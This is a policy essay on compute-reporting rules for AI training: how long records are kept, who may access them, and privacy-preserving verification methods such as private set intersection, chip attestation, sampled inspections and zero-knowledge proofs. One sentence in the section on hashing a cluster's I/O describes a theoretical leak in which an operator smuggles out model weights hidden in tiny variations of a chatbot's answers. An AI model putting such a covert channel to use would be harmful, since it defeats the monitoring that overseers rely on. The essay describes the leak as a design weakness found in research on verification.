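Removing identities early can reduce the risk of keeping the rest of a record. Once an official decides that a training report needs no action, the agency could delete the contact person's name and keep the company, the size of the run and the dates. Removing the company's name as well would achieve less, since the size and date may still identify the developer. Keeping only yearly totals would protect the developer better, if several companies contributed to each total.

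Lawmakers can choose badly when they set a separate period for each field, though the approach sounds sensible. In 2011, Slovenia required companies to keep telephone data for 14 months and internet data for 8, and Malta and Slovakia also chose shorter periods for internet data. Yet according to the Commission's figures, investigators tended to ask for internet data later than for telephone data.

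The usefulness of one field can also depend on another. Suppose a provider keeps payment details for five years but deletes its record of who rented which server address after one year. An investigator who finds an attacking address 18 months later can't link it to the payment details, so keeping them has little benefit. Lawmakers should identify which records an investigator needs to link and set the same retention period for them.

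### Holds, backups and proof

Every retention limit needs an exception for open cases, known as a hold, which suspends deletion of particular records. A badly designed hold can turn into permanent retention, so each hold should name the case and the customer and expire unless an official renews it and gives a reason in writing. Someone outside the company should decide on holds.

Australia's experience shows how holds and reviews can fail even under close supervision. Every six months, the Commonwealth Ombudsman inspects how law-enforcement agencies use powers such as covert tracking and listening devices. In March 2024, the Ombudsman criticized the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission for holding information that was probably more than five years old and unlikely to relate to any proceedings (Commonwealth Ombudsman 2024). He recommended an immediate review and said it should not take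 up to seven years. The Ombudsman's *Surveillance information continues to be retained after authorised for destruction* (2025) describes a simpler failure, in which information remained after officials had approved its deletion. The Ombudsman's *Report on agencies’ compliance with the Surveillance Devices Act 2004 (Cth)* (2026) found that one agency's guidance for investigators misstated their duty to keep checking whether they still needed the data.

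These agencies had a legal duty to destroy data and an inspector who checked whether they did. Most compute providers would have neither under the draft cloud rule. Many companies still delete data by hand. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* cites a 2024 survey in which fewer than half of organizations had even partly automated their retention processes.

When a provider deletes a customer's file from its main system, copies also remain in earlier backups. Searching every backup for one file is slow and can damage the rest, so companies usually let whole backups expire on a fixed cycle. If the cycle is 90 days, a file with a two-year limit could remain for up to two years and three months, and the rule should explicitly allow for this. The provider must also keep a list of deleted file numbers so that it can delete those files again if it restores an old backup.

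A provider can dispose of records faster by encrypting each month's records with a separate key and destroying the key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups, but only if nobody has copied the key or saved an unencrypted version. Records under a hold need their own key, or the provider will have to keep the whole month's records readable for a single open case.

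A provider can produce evidence that its deletion process works, though it can't prove that no copy exists. A deletion log would list each deleted file's number, type and deletion date, but not its contents. An inspector could pick numbers from the log and check that those files are gone from the main system, the backups and the systems of any outside identity-checking company. The inspector should also look for files that are past their retention deadline but missing from the log, because a provider that forgot to delete a file would probably have forgotten to list it too.

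### Why an American agency can't simply delete its copy

Under the Federal Records Act and related laws, Commerce could not destroy a training report after two years unless the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, had approved a records schedule covering that type of record. The schedule either sets a date for destroying the records or requires the Archives to keep them permanently. The agency proposes the schedule, the Archives staff assess whether the records have lasting legal or historical value, and the public can comment. Until the Archivist approves a schedule, officials must treat the records as permanent, and anyone who willfully and unlawfully destroys federal records can go to prison.

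These laws exist because officials could otherwise destroy evidence of their own decisions, which is a strong argument here. If a model caused a disaster, investigators would want to know whether the government had received a report on its training and what officials did about it, but they wouldn't need a contact person's telephone number. A retention schedule could set a short period for customer details and a longer one for a brief record of when the report arrived, who reviewed it and what they decided.

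A promise in the regulation to delete the records would therefore not be enough. Commerce should propose the schedule along with the rule and get it approved before the first report arrives, since any reports received before then will be kept as permanent records. Existing schedules may cover license applications under the November 2026 export rule, because Commerce has handled such applications for decades, but regular reports on AI training would probably need a new schedule.

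Agencies must follow an approved schedule, but many schedules let an agency keep records longer if its work requires them, which makes the scheduled date nearly another minimum. The regulation, or preferably a statute, would have to set a maximum period and the grounds for extending it. A lawsuit or a pending request under the Freedom of Information Act can also postpone destruction.

None of this applies to the provider's copy, because a company's own files are not federal records. A government that wants records deleted on schedule therefore has another reason to leave them with providers.

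### One short period or several?

A single retention period for all records, such as one year, is easy for staff to understand and for inspectors to check, since any file older than that is a violation unless it is under a hold. It also avoids arguments about how long to keep each field. Germany's constitutional court would probably have preferred a short period, since it held in 2010 that six months was at the upper limit of what was proportionate for telephone and internet data.

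Short retention limits hinder slow investigations. A one-year limit would have covered 98% of requests in the Commission's 2008 figures, but only 36% of those from Australia's competition regulator in 2024–25.

Staged deletion keeps detailed records briefly and a short summary for longer. The periods below are illustrative:

| Record | Who holds it | When the clock starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
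| Scan of an identity document | Provider | When the check is complete | Delete within days and keep a one-line description |
| Customer's logins | Provider | Date of each entry | Delete after 1 year |
| Rented server addresses, with the matching name and payment details | Provider | When that rental ends | Delete after 2 years |
| Full training report | Government | When the run ends | After 2 years, reduce to company, ultimate parent, size and dates |
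| Reduced training report | Government | When the run ends | Delete after 5 years, except for yearly totals |

If the government received 20,000 training reports a year, kept each in full for two years, and then kept a reduced version for three more, it would hold 40,000 full reports and 60,000 reduced ones. Keeping every report in full for five years would leave it with 100,000 full reports. Deleting every report after two years would leave it with 40,000 and nothing older, so being able to look back five years means keeping 60,000 short entries, mostly about companies. That seems justified for export control, where the government is likely to need to know, several years later, who rented the chips and which company owned the customer. It would be hard to justify for a general identity check, because the short entries would then be about students and freelancers.

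A five-year retention period would be shorter than the ten-year limitation period, so a prosecutor might lose an old case, although a hold would preserve the evidence in any case that had already begun. Keeping every report for ten years would double the number on file, and the published figures, though weak, suggest that investigators would rarely request data that old.

Staged deletion is harder to carry out than deleting everything at once, and the Australian inspections suggest that the people doing it will make mistakes. Large cloud companies can automate five retention periods without much trouble. A small hosting company that still deletes files by hand would probably do better with one short period for all its records, and few of its customers could afford a training run large enough to report.

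Whichever approach lawmakers choose, the first retention periods will be partly guesswork. Lawmakers could require agencies to publish the age of every record they request from providers, as Australia does, and whether the record helped. If after three years nobody had used a login record more than six months old, lawmakers would have good grounds to halve the one-year period.

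## Who should be able to see the records, and for what purposes?

Retention limits reduce the number of records on file, but lawmakers still have to decide who may read the rest. Even a short training notice would reveal a lot about a large customer. A rival could use the size and dates of a run to estimate its cost and when to expect the new model. A series of notices would show whether the customer's spending was still growing, and how fast.

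Payment and ownership details would show who funded the run. An investor that pays a startup's bill in cloud credits may not have announced the deal, and anyone who learned of it early could trade on that information. A foreign intelligence service would want to know which provider holds an unfinished model, and until when. The training report in the 2024 draft cloud rule also includes security details that would help a thief choose a target.

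### Could the overseers misuse the file?

One argument against building such a file is that the officials in charge could use it for their own ends. An official who favored one developer could question a rival's provider every time the rival started a run, and the draft rule wouldn't require an explanation. Another official could give a competitor's schedule to a company they hoped to work for. A university lab that had criticized the administration might face questions about its funders, while labs with similar runs faced none. From outside, this could look like ordinary oversight, because only the officials would know how they had treated everyone else.

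The worry has precedents. Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax records after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Conflicts of interest have arisen more recently. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary organization whose staff soon sought access to several agencies' records. According to *Brief for State Appellees* (2026), which 19 states filed in a lawsuit over Treasury data, the DOGE member who came to oversee the government's payment bureau was also chief executive of a private software company. Elon Musk, whom plaintiffs in another case described as DOGE's de facto head, controlled the AI developer xAI. Neither case shows that anyone took data for a private company, but an office collecting compute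 reports couldn't assume that everyone with access had no stake in the contents.

Supporters of reporting can reply that a government without such a file can't oversee the largest developers. It would know only what they chose to disclose, and officials can't ask about a dangerous run they don't know exists. Favoritism could also survive without the file, since officials would rely on the companies they already talked to. With a standard form, every developer at least answers the same questions. Officials who want to punish a critic can already use contracts, licenses and investigations, so the file would add to a power they already have.

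This reply is a persuasive argument for having a file, but it justifies access only for the few officials who decide whether to contact a developer, not for someone negotiating a trade deal or buying AI services for the government.

The head of the agency is harder to restrain. When DOGE sought access to Social Security records, career officials resisted and then resigned, and a new acting head granted the request, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). A rule does little to restrain an agency head who can waive it, so at least some controls on compute reports have to depend on people outside the agency.

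### Theft from outside

The Commerce Department, which would receive reports under the draft rule, has lost data to foreign hackers twice in recent years. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network-management software from SolarWinds, which supplied many federal agencies. The hackers read email at Commerce's telecommunications agency and at the Treasury, where Senator Ron Wyden said they had broken into dozens of accounts. They had been inside government networks for months when FireEye, a private security company they had also hacked, discovered the operation. The United States sanctioned Russia in April 2021, and in May President Biden ordered agencies to adopt stronger login checks, encryption and better logging.

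In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was restricting chip exports to China. The State Department, another victim, noticed the intrusion because it had paid for detailed logs of access to its mailboxes. Microsoft later gave more customers these logs at no extra charge. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable.

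In both cases the hackers got what they wanted from email, without breaking into a specialized database. If an official had attached a compute report to a message in one of those accounts, the hackers could have read it however well the department protected its reporting system. Rules about permitted purposes would not have stopped them. The remedies are fewer copies, a ban on emailing reports, stronger logins and early deletion.

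### Leaks by insiders

In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports. The reports covered about $2 trillion in transfers and showed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they suspected of crimes. Natalie Mayflower Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, had already pleaded guilty to conspiring to give such reports to a BuzzFeed reporter. In 2021, a judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

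The leak strengthened the case for a law on company ownership, which Congress passed a few months after the stories appeared. But it also exposed people whom banks had only suspected and who never had a chance to respond. Giving fewer employees access and logging their searches would make such leaks harder. Edwards described herself as a whistleblower. Employees also need a protected way to take concerns to Congress or an inspector general. Without one, an official who finds wrongdoing in the compute file may see a journalist as the only option.

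Other insiders are careless. According to the states' brief, Marko Elez, a DOGE engineer at the Treasury, emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet of personal data to another agency. The Treasury had monitoring tools on his laptop but didn't detect the message immediately.

NPR's *Government investigating new claims DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026) describes a whistleblower's more serious but unproven claim that a former DOGE engineer kept copies of databases on almost every living American. The Social Security Administration's inspector general was reviewing a complaint about a former DOGE employee at the time. If someone did take such copies, revoking that person's account would not recover them.

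### New uses ordered by officials

Officials can also openly use records for a new purpose, believing or at least arguing that the law allows it. This can affect far more people than a leak.

In April 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which then asked about 1.28 million people. The IRS could verify only 47,289 of them, and it mistakenly provided additional address information for fewer than 5% of those, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026).

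Tax law allows some such sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in February 2026 that the IRS can probably give out addresses in response to a complete request. But the request must include the taxpayer's address, name the investigator responsible and explain why the information is relevant. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that brought a similar lawsuit, notes that the IRS procedure let ICE leave these out. Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that on September 8, 2026, the same court upheld an order blocking the procedure. The government has asked an appeals court in Boston to lift a separate block.

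The Social Security case has gone less well for the people whose records are at issue. A district judge restricted DOGE's access in 2025, but the Supreme Court suspended the order. In April 2026, nine of the Fourth Circuit's 15 participating judges found that unauthorized access probably counts as an injury even if nobody misuses the data. They compared it to a psychiatrist giving a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The court still canceled the restriction. Judge Heytens wrote the lead opinion on this point, which represented the views of only three judges. He reasoned that the plaintiffs might later win damages or an order to destroy the data.

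The case continues. The district judge allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence about DOGE's access. In its *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), the Social Security Administration argued that the dispute was moot because its DOGE team no longer existed. In June, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to withdraw the permission in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026).

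In February 2025, a judge limited DOGE's access to Treasury payment systems, then allowed individual members in after they completed vetting and training, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. The restrictions worked while they lasted, but the lawsuit didn't settle whether the original access was legal. A judge dismissed the case in September 2026, partly because DOGE had dissolved, according to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*.

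Compute customers would probably have less chance of stopping a new use in court. The tax case depended on precise statutory conditions, and the draft cloud rule has none for a judge to enforce. Heytens relied on damages under the Privacy Act, which companies and most foreigners can't claim.

### What each access control stops

No single control works well against hackers, leakers and the officials in charge.

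| Control | Outside theft | Insider leak | New official use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named users and purposes | Little effect | Reduces the number who could leak | Strong if a statute sets them |
| Recorded reason for each search | None | Discourages browsing | Strong if someone checks the reasons |
| Judge's approval to reveal identities | Helps if names are stored elsewhere | Helps if names are stored elsewhere | Strong |
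| Custody split between bodies | Strong | Strong | Depends on who controls the bodies |
| Tamper-evident logs | Help detect it | Help identify the leaker | Provide evidence afterward |
| Outside audit | Finds weak security | Finds unusual access | Finds it, often late |
| Notice to customers | None | None | Lets customers object |
| Penalties | Little effect | Deter | Weak if superiors approve |
| Published totals | None | None | Reveal large programs |

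A rule can list the officials who may see the records and the decisions they may use them for. It should also exclude anyone with a financial interest in an AI or cloud company. But people with access may not keep to the listed purposes. In *AFSCME v. SSA*, the plaintiffs' lawyer sent the appeals court the government's corrections to its earlier statements about DOGE's work at Social Security (Swift, 2026). The DOGE team was supposed to look for fraud and waste. Its members had completed privacy training, yet one signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results. The agency hadn't approved the agreement and had seen no evidence that its data reached the group.

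Requiring officials to record a reason for each search and link it to a case makes idle browsing riskier, but an official in a hurry may type anything. A district judge observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" as a taxpayer's address and still received the real one from the IRS, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. For compute records, the system could reject any search without a valid case number, and a second official could review a sample of the recorded reasons each week.

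Officials could first see a run's size and dates with a code in place of the customer's name, and need a judge's approval to learn the name. The judge would be outside the agency and could refuse a request that looked political. This works poorly for the largest developers, because officials could often guess their identities from the size of the run. It also makes little sense for a notice meant to let officials call the developer. It works much better for the names of individual owners and the login records of ordinary customers. Judges normally hear only the government's side of such applications, so a well-written but misleading one may succeed.

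A government could split custody of the records, with one office holding the figures and another the names, so that a hacker or leaker would need access to both. But if both offices answered to the same president, they could be ordered to combine their files. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes how several agencies built a central database containing Social Security numbers and citizenship data. Leaving the names with the providers would separate the records more strongly, since a government request would then have to go through a company that could challenge it.

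In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it. If the agency regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body, nobody can later change or remove an old entry without being noticed.

The Social Security corrections show how useful access records can be, even without this feature. The agency established that a DOGE member had last searched personal data at about 9:30 a.m. on March 24, 2025, four days after a court order restricting access. It also found that another member had never used access granted after the order. But it made these discoveries months later, and it couldn't determine what data team members had shared through an outside server over ten days or whether that data still existed. An agency therefore needs to review its logs promptly and limit what users can download.

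Outside auditors can compare the reasons officials gave for their searches with the cases they were working on, and check whether some companies were searched more often than similar ones. This is the best way to detect favoritism, which a customer can't see from its own file alone. But audits usually happen after the damage is done, and officials may remove auditors who cause trouble. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. An auditor who reports to Congress would be harder to remove.

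If customers were notified when officials requested their details, a developer that learned of three requests in a month could complain to a court or a journalist. But it couldn't undo the disclosure, and notice wouldn't help a customer that lacked the money or legal rights to object.

*Penalties.* Prison is a credible threat to an employee who sells a competitor's schedule, but not to a hacker in another country. It also does little to deter someone whose superiors support the misuse. According to the states' brief, Elez resigned from DOGE in February 2025 but was apparently reappointed to another of its teams. If customers could sue for damages, enforcement would depend less on prosecutors who work for the same administration.

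An agency could publish how many customers it searched for, how many names it received and how many requests it refused. If the number of searches rose from 200 to 20,000 in a year, journalists and legislators would know to ask why. But the totals wouldn't reveal that officials had targeted a single critic. Because there are so few large developers, the agency would also need to publish ranges instead of exact small numbers, or readers might work out which company was under investigation.

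### FinCEN's rule for ownership records

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The rule that governs access to those reports, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023), combines several of these controls. There are six groups of permitted recipients, as Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Publishes Final Rule on Access to Beneficial Ownership Information* (2024) sets out:

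| Recipient | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Federal national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies | The agency certifies that it needs the data for such work and explains its relevance |
| State, local and tribal law enforcement | A court has authorized the agency to seek the data |
| Foreign authorities | They meet specific criteria and apply through a federal agency |
| Banks and others with a duty to check customers | The company whose owners are listed consents |
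| Regulators of those institutions | They use the data to supervise customer checks |
| Treasury employees | Their official duties require access |

Before a detective in Chicago can look up who owns a company that rents chips, the detective's department needs an agreement with FinCEN and approved security procedures. A court must also authorize the department to seek the data. The department must record the date of each request, who made it and why, and must audit its use of the system every year and report the results to FinCEN. Anyone who knowingly uses or discloses the data without authorization faces up to five years in prison.

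For compute reports, the rule's main weakness is that an FBI agent could make the same search without a judge's approval. Congress evidently trusted federal agencies more than local police, but the worry with compute reports is mostly that the federal government will misuse them. The rule also lets national security agencies search for a very broad range of purposes, and owners don't receive notice when someone looks them up.

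A compute rule could correct these weaknesses while keeping the certifications, logs, audits and penalties. A small team would see training notices and use them only to decide whether to contact a developer. Export-control officers would see license applications, but they would see a training notice only if it concerned a customer they were already examining. Criminal investigators would need a judge's approval to see the names of individual owners or login records. Other departments would see only totals.

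The access rule still exists, but it now protects much less information. FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they don't have to name American owners. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announced that FinCEN would delete the information exempt Americans had already submitted. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* notes that FinCEN is coordinating this one-time deletion with the National Archives.

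An official would therefore not find out from FinCEN's database who controlled a Delaware company renting 5,000 chips. Cloud providers never had access to the database.

The Treasury presented the exemption as relief for small businesses. Tight access rules protect people whose data the government holds, but they don't reduce the work of reporting it. A broad identity check on cloud customers could also lose political support because of that work, even if officials guarded the files carefully.

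### Do approvals and notice get in the way of investigations?

Investigators can reasonably object that each approval takes time, and that a customer who learns of an inquiry may destroy evidence or move to another provider. The Trump administration told the appeals court that the block on IRS data was impeding criminal investigations. According to Law & Crime, the judges replied, "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court". Their reply settles the legal point, but lawmakers designing a new rule still have to decide how much delay to accept.

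The delay should matter little for very large training runs. A run that lasts for weeks leaves time for a judge to consider an application, and with few such customers, there would be few applications. Notifying the developer wouldn't reveal the existence of the initial report, since the developer would have supplied its stated use. But it might reveal later suspicions, for example if officials asked several providers about the same company.

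Tracing a cyberattack is more urgent. A freezing order would preserve the records while investigators waited for approval to read them. If waiting would be dangerous, they could read the records before applying for approval. American foreign-intelligence law already allows this for surveillance, as long as the government applies to a court within seven days. A compute rule could require investigators to delete the data if the court refused.

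Notice to customers can also be delayed. The Stored Communications Act lets courts delay some notices for up to 90 days at a time if telling the customer would endanger an investigation. Under a similar rule for compute records, officials could trace the owners of a suspected shell company without alerting it, but would have to return to a judge for more time. Some counterintelligence cases may justify never telling the customer. In those cases, an outside auditor should be able to read the file instead.

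Case-by-case approval would seriously impede searches as large as ICE's request to the IRS. If a judge spent ten minutes on each of the 1.28 million names, the reviews would take more than 200,000 hours. Investigators pursuing a particular customer could tolerate the delay, but officials who wanted to search everyone would have to ask Congress for a different rule.

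## Can a government check compute use without holding customer data?

Access controls protect records that an authority already holds. In 2025 and 2026, researchers worked on ways for officials to learn one fact about a customer's computing while the provider or developer keeps the underlying records. None of these methods appears to have run across a whole data center on real customers' work. Ordinary billing systems already run at that scale, and officials can get answers from them without new technology.

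### Matching customers across providers

In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations is split equally among four providers. The authority wants to know that the four shares belong to the same run. It does not need information about any other customer.

Providers could replace each customer's name with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from text by a standard formula. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can run the formula backward. But anyone can hash likely inputs and look for a match. If providers hashed eight-digit company registration numbers, a laptop testing a million a second could try all 100 million possibilities in 100 seconds. Names are even easier to guess, since few companies train models this large.

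A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the formula, so an office without the key can't test its guesses. But all four providers need the same key, and an official who got it from any of them could decode every list.

Private set intersection avoids the shared key. It lets several parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One version works like this:

1. Each provider turns the registration number of each customer's ultimate parent into a code, *c*, and raises it to a secret power. The arithmetic is of a kind that nobody can feasibly reverse.
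2. It shuffles the list and passes it to the other three providers in turn, and each applies its own secret power.
3. The order of the powers makes no difference, so the same parent ends up with the same final code, *c^(abcd)*, on every list.
4. The authority compares the final lists. To test a guess, it would need the help of all four providers.

The usage figures need separate protection. Counting in units of 10^24 operations, each provider has a figure of 25 for this customer. It splits the figure into two random-looking numbers and sends them to two different offices, which keep only the last three digits of any sum:

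| | Office A receives | Office B receives | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 940 | 085 | 025 |
| Provider 2 | 310 | 715 | 025 |
| Provider 3 | 562 | 463 | 025 |
| Provider 4 | 127 | 898 | 025 |
| Total | 939 | 161 | 100 |

Neither 939 nor 161 means anything alone, but together they give 100, or 10^26 operations. The offices can also run a joint calculation that reveals only whether a code's total has reached 100. When a total has reached 100, they tell each provider which row of its list matched, and the provider supplies the customer's name. The authority still learns how many customers are on each list and how many providers each code appears with, unless the providers add dummy entries.

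The providers have to trust the two offices not to combine their numbers, so at least one office should be outside the government. A provider could also cheat by listing a rival's customer with zero usage and waiting to learn whether the row matched. Inspectors would need to check that listed customers exist.

An ordinary server could run the cryptography for a few hundred large customers in seconds. Most of the effort would go into writing the software and agreeing on identifiers. Google has used a related method to measure how much people who saw an advertisement later spent. *Federated Analytics* (2023), a survey of ways to analyze data without pooling it, describes systems in which a single cloud compares encrypted lists only after every participant agrees. In one, participants add secret test entries to catch a cloud that tampers with the results. But another design, which handles large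 lists better, can't add up figures, so a compute regulator couldn't adopt just any existing system.

The matching works only if providers identify customers the same way. If one provider records a customer's parent company and another records only the subsidiary, the codes won't match. A developer could also avoid a match by using four shell companies with different parents on paper. Providers could run a second match on coded bank account numbers, which would catch a developer that paid all four bills from one account but not a developer that used four accounts. For individual customers, the codes would probably still count as personal data under EU law.

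### Signed statements from the chips

Matching also relies on providers to enter the right usage figures. A chip could instead report its own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates for AI workloads that rely on secure boot, which stops a machine from starting system software without an approved signature. An operator loading a job declares whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the model and the data. The approved software logs the job, and the hardware signs the log with a secret key stored inside it.

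A compute report would need only a code identifying the customer, the type of job and the number of operations. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. If each chip signed a daily statement of its operations, one provider's 24,000 chips would produce 720,000 statements during a 30-day run. Confidential computing could add these up in a protected area that the machine's owner can't access, and sign a single total of 2.5 × 10^25. The authority would see the total but not the customer's software, data or daily pattern of work. It would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approves the software, and it would need some assurance that nobody had tampered with the machines or left some of them out.

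I think this adds little for a cloud customer, because the bill already gives a maximum that the customer can hardly alter. It would be more useful for a developer with its own data centers, because no outside provider bills that developer.

The technology is also not ready for large runs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged it better suited to checks on a single GPU than to certifying a whole frontier run, although Nvidia had indicated it would extend support to work spread over many GPUs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that existing methods need the protected area of a machine to hold the entire model, but large models are too big to train even on a whole machine. That paper covers checks on code and data. A simple counter of operations would need much less memory, but nobody seems to have tested one across a cluster.

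### Committing to records in advance

A developer can also commit to a record now and reveal it only if a question arises. It gives the authority a hash of the record, called a commitment. The developer can't substitute a different record later, because its hash wouldn't match. If the record contains a model's billions of internal numbers, nobody can recover them from the hash by guessing, because there are too many possible versions to try.

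Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an inspection system around this idea:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. The copy stays with the chip's owner.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, and gives inspectors hashes of it.
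3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. The developer shows, through a procedure that keeps the transcript confidential, that the run it describes would have produced those snapshots. Inspectors then know how large the run was.

Random checks make this affordable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses 4,030 of them for a year on a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a given month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is therefore:

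0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 0.038

Over 60 checks a year, the chance of finding at least one such chip is:

1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 0.90

For a run of about 10^25 operations, the same company would need 771 checks. Shavit also estimated that catching every run of that size in the world would take 232,000 checks a year, or about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

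Shavit acknowledges gaps in the design. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit can't show a violation, so the 90% figure applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors could address this by setting their own threshold at half the legal limit. Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and some chips would need an exemption because they do other scientific work.

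Jin and colleagues built a smaller system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data). The company divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and commits to the values at the edges of each block. Later the customer picks some blocks, and a protected area on the company's ordinary processors recomputes them and returns only the result. A government inspector could take the customer's place. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the system slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

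In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world to hash whatever passes through. The inspector receives only the hashes and can later demand that the operator account for a random selection of them. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, however much traffic there was. The team has not yet tested the design in hardware. It also found a serious theoretical leak, in which a dishonest operator of 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding data in tiny variations in a chatbot's answers.

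This design would serve data minimization poorly. The operator has to store everything the devices hash for as long as the agreement requires, including users' questions and the model's answers. The government would hold only hashes, but the company could end up keeping millions of private conversations long after it would otherwise have deleted them. A rule about the size of training runs could require commitments to usage records alone. It would also have to set a deadline for checks that falls before the deletion date, because nobody can check a hash against a deleted record.

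### Proving a training run mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer wouldn't have to open its records, even to an inspector. The proof shows mathematically that a computer ran a particular calculation correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that a committed dataset and starting model led to a committed final model after a certain number of steps, and the authority could work out the number of operations from that. The authority would have to trust the mathematics and the software but not the chip manufacturer.

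The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof:

| What the proof covers | Largest model tested | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step of an image-recognition model | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues, on the Kaizen system |
| One pass of a text through a language model | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes | Xia and colleagues, on zkLLM |
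| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on to a language model | 13 billion parameters | About 5.5 minutes | Xia and colleagues, on VeriLoRA |
| A finished model's score on an auditor's test | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the parts tested | Liang and colleagues |

The method in the third row comes closest to a proof of training for language models. Xia and colleagues found that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, proving a training step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it. At the low end, proving every step of a 30-day run on the same hardware would take about 410 years. These experiments trained only an add-on to the model, whereas a frontier run updates the whole model.

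*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest method in the table, which avoids this overhead by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score. A regulator might use this to check a safety claim, but the score doesn't show how much computing went into the model.

The computing power needed for such proofs may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues cite a report by the company Attestable that it can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (short pieces of text) per second on one H100 chip, although producing text takes much less computation than training.

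Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a developer could prove only a random sample of its training steps. The developer would commit to its data, starting model and design before training, and to selected intermediate results during it. An auditor's device would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't invent a run. The auditor would then choose at random which steps the developer must prove. The paper names compute thresholds as the first use. It estimates that training would cost 2% to 10% more, not counting the proofs, and that a working demonstration is about three years away.

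These are estimates for a system nobody has built, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centers and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Several leading models have worked this way. I wouldn't base a reporting rule on the three-year estimate.

Even an efficient proof would have limits. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to solve this by keeping the description of the model private. A more basic problem is that a proof of one run doesn't show that the developer didn't carry out another. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead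 proposes checking that a data center's work has a property that inference naturally has and frontier training can't have. Operators could then show, without revealing what they were doing, that they weren't training a frontier model.

### Asking questions at the provider

The simplest method is to leave the records with the provider and send an inspector to ask about them. The inspector could ask which corporate groups had used more than 17 million chip-hours in the past 90 days. The provider would search its billing system while the inspector watched, and the inspector would compare a random sample of invoices with the machines' logs. The authority would take away only a short list of names, or no names if no group had exceeded the threshold. FinCEN already does something similar remotely when it asks banks about named suspects.

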